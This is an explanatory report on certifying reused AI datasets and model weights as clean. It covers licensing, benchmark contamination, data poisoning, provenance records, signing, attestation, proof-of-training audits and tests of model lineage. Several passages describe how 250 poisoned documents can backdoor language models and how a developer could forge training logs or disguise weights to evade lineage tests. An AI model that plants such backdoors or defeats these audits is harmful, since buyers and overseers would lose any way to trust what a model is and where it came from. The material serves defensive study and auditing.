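# Can reused training data and model components be certified as clean?

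## What does it mean to call a dataset or a model clean?

Developers build many new AI models from older ones, by starting from weights that another company has published, training on answers that an earlier model wrote, or attaching a small file of extra weights that a stranger has posted online. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing such material, hosts more than two million models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. The reused material may carry something unwanted, such as text copied without permission, the answers to a test, or a deliberately planted flaw. A buyer or a regulator would like a certificate that the material is free of such problems. The certificate would be a statement by a named body that the material met a stated standard, on stated evidence and under stated conditions. Whether anyone can honestly issue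 one depends on what "clean" means.

### How developers make models and reuse them

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training sets the weights. The program predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It does this trillions of times. The finished weights contain no list of the texts used to train them, which is a large part of why it is difficult to certify a model as clean.

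Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute published the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. The team first pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web pages and academic PDFs (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). They then trained them on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and general knowledge, and after that on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had little training in answering requests. To teach it to answer them, the team used fine-tuning, which means further training on a much smaller dataset. They trained the base model on worked answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.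 For the larger model, the whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, and about 47 of those days came before fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Anyone who starts from the finished base model avoids most of that cost.

Every stage produces something that others can reuse. These reusable parts include the text collection, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at some point in training. They also include adapters. A fine-tuner can freeze the original weights, train a small set of additional weights beside them, and share that set as a separate file or merge it into the model later. The most common technique is LoRA. A model's outputs can also become training data for another model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and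 colleagues, 2026) defines this practice, distillation, as training a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher.

Composer 2, which the coding-assistant company Cursor released in March 2026, reuses another model's weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company compared possible base models on coding knowledge and a few other measures and chose Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then continued the pretraining on a mix made up mostly of code, fine-tuned briefly on coding tasks, and ran reinforcement learning in simulated versions of its own product. A Cursor executive said publicly that about a quarter of the total computation came from the Kimi base, according to VentureBeat. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same checkpoint, Cursor puts the share of later training at 85 per cent. Neither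 figure measures how much of what Kimi K2.5 learned remains in the Composer models.

Olmo reuses data. The fine-tuning set for its reasoning models holds about 2.25 million examples, with questions drawn largely from existing public collections. The answers, which include step-by-step reasoning, came mostly from two other models, QwQ-32B (from Alibaba) and DeepSeek R1 (from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek). The team generated and filtered many of these answers itself and took others ready-made, including more than 100,000 from the SYNTHETIC-2 collection. So although Olmo's makers published everything they had, the model was trained on the output of two models whose makers released the weights but not the training data.

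### Four kinds of contaminant

A contaminant is anything in data or weights that the stated standard rules out, whether it got there accidentally or deliberately. Most concerns fall into four categories.

The most familiar reason to call a dataset unclean is that it contains unlawful or unlicensed material. The Olmo team, for instance, discarded fine-tuning examples with non-commercial or unclear licences. Reading the text is often not enough to tell whether it may be used, because the same paragraph may be an infringement in one company's dataset but not in another's, depending on what the owner agreed to. Model weights also have licences. Kimi K2.5's licence permits commercial use, and Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had access through an authorised partner, but VentureBeat noted that Cursor may not have met the licence's attribution terms.

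A test can't reliably measure a model that has trained on its questions and answers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems drawn from public code repositories, was for some time a standard test of coding ability. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or word-for-word details of the task. Google's model did so from a request that identified the problem only by its ID number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

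Poisoned data consists of training examples that somebody has deliberately inserted or altered to change how the resulting model behaves. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If each document ran to a thousand tokens, the poison would make up about one part in a million of the largest dataset. A standard that required less than 0.01 per cent poisoned data could let through about a hundred times that amount. If an attacker planted 25,000 documents, a filter that removed 99 per cent of them would still leave 250, enough to compromise the models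 tested.

The remaining kind is a trait inherited from the model that wrote the data. Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to prefer owls, had it write only number sequences, and trained a student model on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Researchers dispute how widely this effect applies. It mostly occurs when the teacher and student share a base model, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to adapter training.

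An item can be free of one of these and still contain another. The owl numbers infringe no copyright, contain no exam questions, and would look harmless to any reader. The fixes in SWE-bench are public code that programmers wrote before the benchmark existed. They are a contaminant for a company that reports SWE-bench scores, but good training data for one that never will.

Calling a dataset or model "clean" is therefore useful only with a named contaminant, a limit and a purpose. The Olmo team's check for test questions had all three. The team split each test question into overlapping runs of eight tokens and removed any training example that contained at least half of a question's runs. By that standard, the data are clean even if they include a reworded question that keeps 40 per cent of the original's runs.

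### Origin, absence and equivalence

People who call a dataset or model clean may be making any of three claims. A provenance claim is about where the item came from, who changed it and how. An absence claim is that the item does not contain the contaminant. An equivalence claim is that the item can stand in for a reference item known to be clean, because the two match on stated measures.

Suppose a firm wants maths problems for training a tutoring model, and its standard forbids questions from one national exam. The firm has a reference set that teachers wrote from scratch, which contains no questions from the exam but is expensive to extend. It receives three new files, and will accept any of them as a substitute if a model trained on that file gets the same marks on a fixed list of algebra and geometry exercises as a model trained on the reference set.

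- An archive of a homework forum has perfect records, with every edit signed and dated. Students had posted forty of the exam questions there. Most of the rest is arithmetic, so the resulting model does badly at geometry. Its origin is known, and it is neither free of the contaminant nor a match for the reference.
- A file from an old hard drive has no records at all. It happens to contain no exam questions. It also contains nothing except long division, and a model trained on it fails the exercises.
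- A broker's file, again without papers, produces a model with exactly the marks of the reference. It includes three exam questions, too few to move the marks on exercises that do not touch them.

Each file satisfies one claim and fails the other two, so none of the claims implies another. The claims are also independent in real cases. Composer 2 is now publicly known to descend from Kimi K2.5, but that doesn't establish whether Kimi's pretraining text contained test answers or poisoned pages. Llama-2 and open_llama share a design, but open_llama is an independent reproduction with separately trained weights, so matching architectures don't prove common descent.

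A dataset's provenance can still be evidence that it is free of contamination. Cursor built a private benchmark from its own engineers' coding sessions, and argues in its report that these tasks avoid the contamination that affects public tests. The inference is sensible, but it holds only if the sessions never entered anyone's training data, including Cursor's.

Some buyers care about a model's origin itself. US officials have considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Proof that a Chinese base model behaves perfectly doesn't help a buyer who refuses to use one.

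### What a certificate adds, and the two ways it can be wrong

A developer can make any of these claims about its own product. ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard for these terms, calls that a declaration. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former world association of accreditation bodies, gives the standard's definition of certification as a statement by a third party about "products, processes, systems or persons". Because the list includes both processes and products, a certificate might state that a filtering process ran correctly without stating that the filtered data contain no contaminant. The standard also notes, in wording reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, that such an assurance does not by itself amount to a legal guarantee.

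The launch of Composer 2 shows what a third party might contribute. Cursor's announcement did not mention Kimi, its base model. Within hours, a developer routed the product's traffic through a proxy and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". A co-founder conceded that leaving out the base had been "a miss", as The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reported. The announcement misled by omission, and a declaration can always mislead this way because the model's developer decides what to include. A certifier follows requirements that somebody else wrote, so if one of them is to name the base model, a missing answer is easy to notice. The certifier also has less to lose from the answer. However, an independent certifier with a weak test will still issue weak certificates.

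Any test can wrongly pass a contaminated item or reject a clean one. Cisco measured both kinds of error in its Model Provenance Kit, a tool that judges whether two models share an origin, using 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs. Help Net Security reports a recall of 94.6 per cent (the share of related pairs that the tool found) and a precision of 98.1 per cent (the share of its "related" verdicts that were right). This means the tool missed three related pairs and wrongly labelled one unrelated pair as related.

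What those rates are worth depends on how common the contaminant is. Take a buyer who refuses descendants of one particular base and screens 1,000 models, of which 20 are descendants. At Cisco's rates the test catches about 19 and passes one. It also rejects 17 or 18 of the 980 innocent models, so nearly half of all rejections are mistakes. If 500 of the 1,000 were descendants, wrongful rejections would be rare, but some 27 descendants would get through, about 5 per cent of everything certified. The test is the same in both cases. A certificate that quotes only an accuracy figure leaves out something the buyer needs. (The rates themselves are rough, given that they rest on four errors.)

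Reducing one error usually increases the other. The Olmo team set its filter to ignore matches on stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols, because these were flagging harmless examples. Each exception keeps clean data in but slightly raises the chance that a real test question could get through. Which error is worse depends on the contaminant. Missing a backdoor may do far more harm than discarding some harmless maths problems.

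A single benchmark can make both errors. SWE-bench Verified, which in effect certifies coding skill, gave credit to models that had seen the answers and also rejected correct work. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that one of its models could not reliably solve, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the tests required a function with a specific name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix under any other name failed.

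Evidence for a certificate can come from an item's history, from inspection of the data, from a model's behaviour, or from its weights. The identifier in Cursor's traffic was a small piece of evidence about history, and the Olmo filter inspected data. OpenAI's questioning of rival models was a black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, while Cisco's tool makes a white-box comparison, which requires the weights. Cloud and colleagues conclude from their owl experiments that safety evaluations may have to examine where models and data came from as well as how models behave. Records of origin are often poor. On open repositories, anyone can remove or edit the metadata, and a model described as trained from scratch may be a modified copy of someone else's.

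## Can a developer prove where data and weights came from?

A developer that wants buyers to believe its account of a model's origin may be willing to keep records, open its files and pay for checks. The strength of its evidence still depends a good deal on when it starts preparing it. It can describe the model at any time and sign the weights once they exist, but the strongest proofs require it to fix the data and the random choices before training begins.

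### Cards and bills of materials

Publishers usually describe a dataset or model on a card, a web page that gives its sources, licence and intended use. Cards vary because each publisher decides what to include. Security agencies want something more uniform, so they have adapted the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) agreed on minimum elements for an AI version, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published jointly with its counterparts in the other six countries.

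For each model, the list should name the producer and describe the lineage, including any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled. For each dataset, it should give the creator, the original sources, and how the developer collected, cleaned and labelled the material. For synthetic data, it should also give the generation method. If Cursor had published such a list with Composer 2, the lineage entry should have included Kimi K2.5. Olmo 3's list would include QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 but could go no further back, because the training data of those two models are not public. The working group tells whoever compiles a list to enter "unknown" when they lack a version number or cannot compute a file's fingerprint, so a list can follow the guidance and still be incomplete.

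CISA calls the elements "not exhaustive or mandatory", according to CyberScoop, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that a list will not secure a supply chain unless companies connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. A list may help most after something has gone wrong. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, gives faster response to security breaches as a purpose. If somebody finds a backdoor in a popular dataset, a company with good lists can look up which of its models used that dataset.

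A list is weak proof of origin because the developer fills it in. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for these lists, record a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic way to verify it, as Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. A list can therefore meet the format's requirements even if the lineage it gives is false.

### Hashes and signatures

Cryptography can at least show that a file is the one the developer released. The basic tool is a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single bit produces an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

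A buyer who has the right hash can therefore check a downloaded copy. But an attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash posted beside it, so the buyer also needs to know that the hash came from the developer. A digital signature lets the buyer check this. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use the public key to sign.

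*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to do this for AI models, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation.

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the release, such as the weights, the settings, the tokenizer and any datasets.
2. It puts all the hashes in one list, called a manifest.
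3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key and saves the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model itself untouched.
4. The buyer's program checks the signature with the public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If anyone has altered even one weight, the comparison fails.

Private keys can leak, and a thief who has one can sign anything. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how developers can avoid long-lived keys. The developer, or the automated training job, logs in through an identity provider and receives a certificate that lasts long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then stores the signature and certificate in a log. By monitoring the log, a company can spot an employee who tries to release a rogue model in its name.

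According to *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025), NVIDIA already signs all of its own models that it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The article appeared on the site of HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing standard. HiddenLayer also sells a model scanner, so it has a commercial reason to stress the limits of signing, but those limits are real. In the SolarWinds attack, backdoored software libraries went unnoticed for months, partly because they had a valid signature. Likewise, if 250 poisoned documents had slipped into a model's pretraining text, the developer would sign the resulting weights in good faith and every buyer's signature check would succeed.

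A signature doesn't show that the signer made the model either, because anyone can download open weights and sign them. If a manifest lists a dataset next to weights, the signature shows that neither has changed since signing, but not that the weights were trained on that dataset. The developers of the standard plan to add fields for training data and hardware. Those fields would still contain the signer's own claims, though the signer couldn't later deny having made them.

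### Attestation by secure hardware

To show that weights came from a particular dataset, a developer needs evidence about the training run. Some computers contain a security chip that can supply it. As the machine starts, the chip records a hash of each piece of software before it runs. The training program can add hashes of its code and data, and finally of the weights. The chip then signs the whole record with a key that never leaves the chip and that the manufacturer has certified. A buyer who trusts the manufacturer and believes that nobody has tampered with the machine has a signed statement, called an attestation, that this code, given these files, produced these weights.

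AICert, an open-source tool from the French company Mithril Security, applies the method to AI training. Mithril says the tool does not audit the training data for poison, so a developer who trains on a poisoned dataset will still get a valid attestation that the model was trained on it. The attestation is still useful if anyone later discovers the poison, because it ties the model to that exact version of the dataset.

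Attestation also covers only the attested run. When a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the chip records a hash of the old weights as an input, but not their history. An attestation of Cursor's training could have linked Composer 2 to a specific Kimi checkpoint. Tracing that checkpoint's history would have required Moonshot to attest its own training when it happened.

### Re-running part of the training

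An auditor can also check a training run by repeating some of it. This method, called proof-of-learning, began as a way to settle who owns a model. The developer keeps a log of checkpoints, the data used between them and the training settings. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the data logged for the next stretch, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The auditor has to allow small differences, because hardware varies in how it rounds numbers and the match will rarely be exact. A thief who has stolen only the final weights would find it hard to invent a log that passes.

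A dishonest developer is harder to guard against than a thief, because it has the real training log and may be willing to put more resources into faking a log than it put into training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this harder problem, which it calls Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer must convince an auditor that particular weights came from training on a particular dataset, and a false dataset should fail even if the developer has worked hard to disguise it.

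Their first defence is to take away the developer's choice of random numbers. Training normally begins from random weights and uses the examples in random order. A cheat could choose "random" starting weights that already lie close to the finished model, or craft examples that push the weights in a convenient direction. Choi and colleagues therefore calculate the random seed, the number from which all the others follow, from the data:

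seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a number the developer picks so that it can run more than one experiment. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example changes the seed and therefore the entire order. The developer cannot craft an example to suit the weights at a particular point in training, because it must fix the data before it can know those weights.

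The second defence relies on the fact that a language model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than other text, an advantage that fades as training continues. The auditor measures this advantage by subtracting the model's error on an example from its average error on text held out of training. If the training log is accurate, the gap is on average largest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on the example. Since the effect shows up in small samples, the auditor can test every stretch of training using 1 per cent of the data. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests add 1.3 per cent to the cost of the original run. For Olmo 3's $2.75 million run, that would be about $36,000.

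They tried the tests on a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million weights and training divided into 18 stretches. In one simulated fraud, they joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, which could hide what the second model had learned earlier. The weights jumped suddenly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before it. In another, they invented checkpoints along a straight line between two real ones. This removed the jump but also the usual pattern of memorization. The tests also detected when the developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used.

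Secretly adding data is harder to catch, and it matters most for a certificate of cleanliness. The memory test can't detect it, because the auditor doesn't know which extra examples to test. Re-running the affected stretch of training exposes even a 5 per cent addition of code from another source, but the auditor has to find that stretch first. A large addition makes the weights move unusually far, which shows the auditor where to look. With a smaller one, the auditor may have to pick stretches at random.

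If the developer added data in only one of the 18 stretches and the auditor re-runs two, the auditor has an 11 per cent chance of picking the right one. On a $2.75 million run, the two repeats would cost around $300,000. If the additions were spread over nine stretches, re-running two would find at least one of them about 76 per cent of the time. Re-running all 18 would show whether any data had been added, but each audit would then cost as much as the training.

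Choi and colleagues say their method misses small additions to the training data, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It can also miss small direct edits to the weights. It does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training material during training, so nobody can hash the data in advance. Both Olmo 3 and Composer 2 finished with reinforcement learning. The method can support a claim about the bulk of the training data, for instance that a model was trained mostly on a stated collection and not on some other one.

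### Proofs that keep the data secret

The auditor in this scheme sees the data, the code and the weights, which many companies would refuse to show anyone. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the weights and data but prevents the developer from swapping them later. The developer then produces a proof that the training calculation was correct, which the auditor can check without repeating the calculation.

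Producing the proof is slow. An earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes for each training step on VGG-11, a network that predates today's language models. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handled language models with up to 13 billion weights by proving only the training of an adapter. For the slowest model tested, a single step on a single example took 249 seconds to prove and another 554 seconds for the commitments, a little over 13 minutes in all. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. At that rate, proving one pass through a fine-tuning set as large as Olmo's, with 2.25 million examples, would take one graphics processor about 57 years. A thousand processors could do it in three weeks, so a rich developer might prove a modest fine-tuning run. The proof would cover only the adapter and would not show how the frozen base model was made.

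By October 2026, the largest model in this line of work still had 13 billion weights, and researchers had turned to proving easier statements. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that proving every training step of a large language model is impractical with current techniques, so they prove a test result instead. The developer commits to its finished weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. Because the auditor chooses the text after the commitment, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and Kimi K2.5 is 80 times that size. More importantly for a claim of origin, such a proof covers only how the finished model behaves, not what data it was trained on.

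If the training data stay hidden, even a faster proof of training would show the auditor only that the developer trained correctly on those data. To learn that the data contain no exam questions, the auditor needs a second proof about their contents or permission to inspect them.

### Two datasets, one set of weights

Buyers often want a developer to prove that it did not train on a particular record. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, found that neither the weights nor a log of checkpoints can prove this. They were studying unlearning, the attempt to remove a record's influence from a trained model, but their argument applies equally to a developer who says it never used the record.

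A training program usually adjusts a model's weights after each batch of examples, not after each example. For every example in the batch, it computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error. Only the average gradient affects the weights, and different batches can have the same average.

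A model with one weight is enough to show this. Its task is to get close to the numbers in its data. For an example x, the error is half the squared difference between x and the weight w, so the gradient is w − x. The weight starts at 0, and with a step size of one half, each step moves it halfway to the average of the batch.

| Step | Batch in the real run | Batch in the forged log | Average of either batch | Weight after the step |
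|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 8 | 4 and 6 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 and 13 | 5 and 9 | 7 | 4.75 |

The real run used 1, 2, 8 and 13, but the forged log lists 4, 5, 6 and 9. The two datasets share no numbers, yet they produce identical checkpoints at every step. If 13 was a record whose owner had refused permission, the developer can hand over the forged log, and an auditor who re-runs both steps will find nothing wrong.

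Real models have far more weights, so a forger is unlikely to find a batch that matches exactly on all of them. A near match is enough, though, because the auditor has to tolerate some rounding error. Thudi and colleagues prove that near matches become common as batches grow. Let σ² be the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all the weights, and let b be the number of examples in a batch. The chance that a batch's average gradient is further than ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²). If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, that chance is at most 10 per cent for batches of 1,000 and 0.1 per cent for batches of 100,000. If two batches' average gradients are both within ε of the mean, they are within 2ε of each other, so either batch can replace the other in the log if the auditor tolerates that much error.

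A general result follows from this. Suppose a developer can choose the batch size and keep drawing new examples from a source that never repeats an example. Then, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of some larger one whose training log can be forged using a completely separate dataset. The forged log contains the same checkpoints and final weights.

In a modest experiment accompanying the proof, the team trained LeNet5, a small image-recognition network, on pictures of handwritten digits. They took individual training steps that had used a particular picture and searched for replacement batches without it. Their search was crude, since they drew batches at random and kept the one that came closest to reproducing the recorded step. With batches of 1,000 pictures, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by about 0.000001 in the team's units. Even when they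 could draw on only a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below 0.0001.

Forging the complete log of a large language model may still be hard. The team replaced single steps in a small network, and a larger model may need much larger batches because σ² adds up over all the weights. But a developer who offers its weights as proof that it never used a record is claiming that no other training history could have produced them. The theorem rules out that claim in general, even if a forgery would be hard in a particular case.

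Forging puts the model's history in doubt. If two runs end in identical weights, the models behave identically, so a backdoor in one is also in the other. A buyer worried about backdoors can still study the weights and doesn't need to know which log is true. But a buyer who cares whether the developer used a record without permission can't find out from the weights, because that depends entirely on the model's history.

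### Committing before training starts

Forging works because the developer can choose the replacement batches after seeing the real run. Forbidding changes to the log doesn't prevent this because, as Thudi and colleagues note, the developer can write a second log. Hardware attestation doesn't fully prevent it either. A developer could train in private with the forbidden record, find harmless batches that have nearly the same effect, and then train on those in an attested run. The attestation would be true, but the model would be almost the same as the one trained on the record.

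Committing to the data in advance removes most of this freedom. If the developer publishes a hash of its complete dataset in a dated public log before training, it can't later substitute another dataset, because the hash would differ. If it also follows Choi and colleagues' rule and calculates the seed from the data, it can't choose which examples go into which batch. In the small example above, a forger who commits to 4, 5, 6 and 9 has to accept whatever pairs the seed produces. If the seed pairs 4 with 9 and 5 with 6, the averages are 6.5 and 5.5, and the weight no longer passes through 2.5 and 4.75. The forger might get lucky with four numbers by trying several values of r, but millions of examples have too many possible orders for guessing to work.

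The commitment also lets an auditor investigate whether the developer used a certain record by searching for it in the committed dataset. If the developer releases only the hashes of the individual examples, the owner of a record can hash it and look for a match. This finds only exact copies, because changing a single comma changes the hash.

A developer can commit to a clean dataset and still add a few extra examples during training. An auditor will catch this only by re-running the part of training where they were added, or if secure hardware has recorded all the training data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proving that a dataset was not used as an unsolved problem. It mentions another possible approach, membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's answers whether the model was trained on a given item.

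The commitment also doesn't cover how the dataset was made. A developer could train one model on forbidden material, use it to generate a million new examples, commit to those, and train a second model on them honestly. The forbidden records would not be in the file, and every check on the second run would succeed. Only the history of the dataset, such as the entry for synthetic data in a bill of materials, would reveal the first model, and that entry is again the developer's own account.

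None of this can be done after training. Moonshot could publish a hash of Kimi K2.5's training data tomorrow, but that would show only that the file existed then. The same is true of any model whose developer made no commitment before training. For these models, a buyer has to look for signs of origin in the weights and in the model's answers.

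## Can an outsider establish origin when the records are missing?

An investigator without records can compare two models, or check how a model responds to a text it may have trained on. In both cases, the investigator looks for a resemblance that would be unlikely if the two were unrelated. These tests can expose a false account of a model's origin, but a failure to find a resemblance is much weaker evidence that the model has no unwanted ancestor.

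### Comparing two sets of weights

Any two language models resemble each other to some extent because they have learned the same languages and often the same web pages, so an investigator needs to know how much resemblance to expect from unrelated models. A hypothesis test starts by assuming that the two developers trained their models independently (the null hypothesis). The p-value is the probability of seeing a resemblance at least this strong if that assumption is true. An investigator who accuses a developer only when the p-value is 0.01 or less will wrongly accuse at most about 1 per cent of independent developers. The p-value does not measure the test's power, which is the share of real descendants it catches.

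Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a p-value. It first compares the two models' configuration files, and if the architectures match closely enough it reports a confirmed match without looking at the weights. Otherwise it calculates five measures:

- how similar the model's internal representations of selected tokens are to one another
- the spread of the sizes of those representations, which reflects how often words appeared in training
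- the weights of the normalisation layers, small layers that rescale signals and change little during fine-tuning
- the overall size of the weights in each layer, from the first to the last
- the weights in corresponding layers, compared directly.

The kit combines these in a weighted average, and Cisco's evaluation used 0.70 as the threshold. The kit recognised every ordinary derivative in the benchmark, including quantized models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory, and models that another organisation had fine-tuned and renamed. Cisco attributes the kit's four errors to drastic changes, such as cutting a 12-layer model to four layers of half the width.

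Cisco set the weights for the five measures using a benchmark of 111 model pairs, and its evaluation also used 111 pairs. If they are the same pairs, the kit will probably do worse on new models than it did in the evaluation. Using the configuration file as a shortcut is also risky, because a shared architecture doesn't prove that one model was derived from the other.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models were trained independently by computing an exact p-value from their weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, which anyone can reorder, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. Because training starts from random weights, similar units in two independent models should share positions only by chance. Fine-tuning leaves the units roughly where they were. An investigator can therefore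 shuffle one model's units many times and check whether the original order matches the other model better than the shuffled orders do. If it matches better than all of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01. A faster version of the test can reach far smaller p-values.

The team tried this on 21 models with the same Llama architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. It even identified a descendant of Llama 2 that had trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The other 141 pairs shared an architecture but no ancestor. Cisco's shortcut could go wrong on such pairs, although Cisco reports that its kit correctly separated Llama 2 from open_llama.

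A dishonest supplier can easily defeat the basic test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust version. It matches similar units in the two models twice, once for each of two sets of weights that a supplier would have to shuffle in the same way, and checks whether the two matchings agree. To imitate a determined supplier, they took a fine-tuned Llama 2 and retrained one block of each layer from scratch, one layer at a time. The test still identified the model every time. It no longer gives an exact p-value, though its results on the 141 unrelated pairs behaved like p-values.

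Both versions count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if one was trained entirely on the other's answers. Cisco counts formal distillation as a link between models, but not shared training data. A finding that two models are "unrelated" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

### Recognising a model from its answers

A buyer of Composer 2 cannot compare its weights with another model's, because Cursor has not published them. The buyer can only ask the model questions. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), like Choi and colleagues' audit, relies on models remembering recent training examples better than earlier ones. If a suspect model predicts the later examples in another model's training run slightly better than the earlier ones, it probably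 descends from that model. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so no independent model could reflect the order of another model's training run.

The investigator asks how probable the suspect model finds each example, ranks the examples from least to most probable, and compares this ranking with the training order. The comparison uses Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

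Here n is the number of examples and dᵢ is the difference between example i's two ranks. Suppose there are four examples, and the suspect model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 0.8. Although this correlation is strong, 4 of the 24 possible orders would score at least as high, so the p-value is 0.17. With real models the correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, but the investigator can use many more examples. A correlation of 0.01 across a million examples would occur by chance less than once in a billion billion tries.

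Some texts are easier than others for any model to predict, which adds noise to the scores. Subtracting an unrelated model's score for each text removes much of this noise. In one case, this cut the number of queries needed about tenfold.

The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers published the training order. The p-value was at most 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. The test also revealed an error in the records of a widely used Pythia model. Its developers had documented it as trained on a deduplicated version of the dataset, but its answers followed the order of the original version (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

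The method requires the ancestor's training order, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The method also depends on the accuser's honesty, because someone who forged a training order after seeing the suspect model's answers could produce any correlation they liked. A court should therefore want proof that the accuser committed to the order before seeing those answers.

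The test is harder when the investigator has only a sample of text and cannot query the model. One approach retrains the end of the ancestor's run several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the original model assigns the text an unusually high probability compared with the retrained copies. With OLMo 2's 7-billion-weight model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001. In experiments on much smaller models, the approach lost its statistical power after the suspect model was fine-tuned on as few as 1 per cent of the number of documents used in the original run.

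### Newer tests and what they survive

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) removed the need for the training order. Its method needs the ancestor's probabilities for each possible answer but only ordinary text from the suspect. It looks for multiple-choice questions that the ancestor consistently and confidently gets wrong, and that an unrelated model rarely gets wrong in the same way. It then puts 40 of these to the suspect, with the options in several orders. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, which any competent model would give.

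On 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, Stemma caught 87.8 per cent of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. The best of four earlier methods caught 19.4 per cent. An investigator could in principle use Stemma to compare Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, but the largest model in the study had 14 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi. Stemma's developers assume that the supplier isn't trying to evade the test. The test questions come from a public exam, so a supplier could train its model to answer them differently. The developers advise against accusing anyone on Stemma's results alone.

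Models may also resemble each other because they share training data. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and measured how much their most likely next tokens overlapped. After a correction for shared vocabulary, unrelated models scored 0.17 on average and fine-tuned models scored 0.33 against their bases. Models trained on identical data but sharing no weights scored 0.35. The last two averages come from only three pairs each, but they show why a high score alone cannot prove descent. When Wu and colleagues searched for the base of five models with known parents, the true base ranked first once and second four times. The models ranked above it were mostly close relatives.

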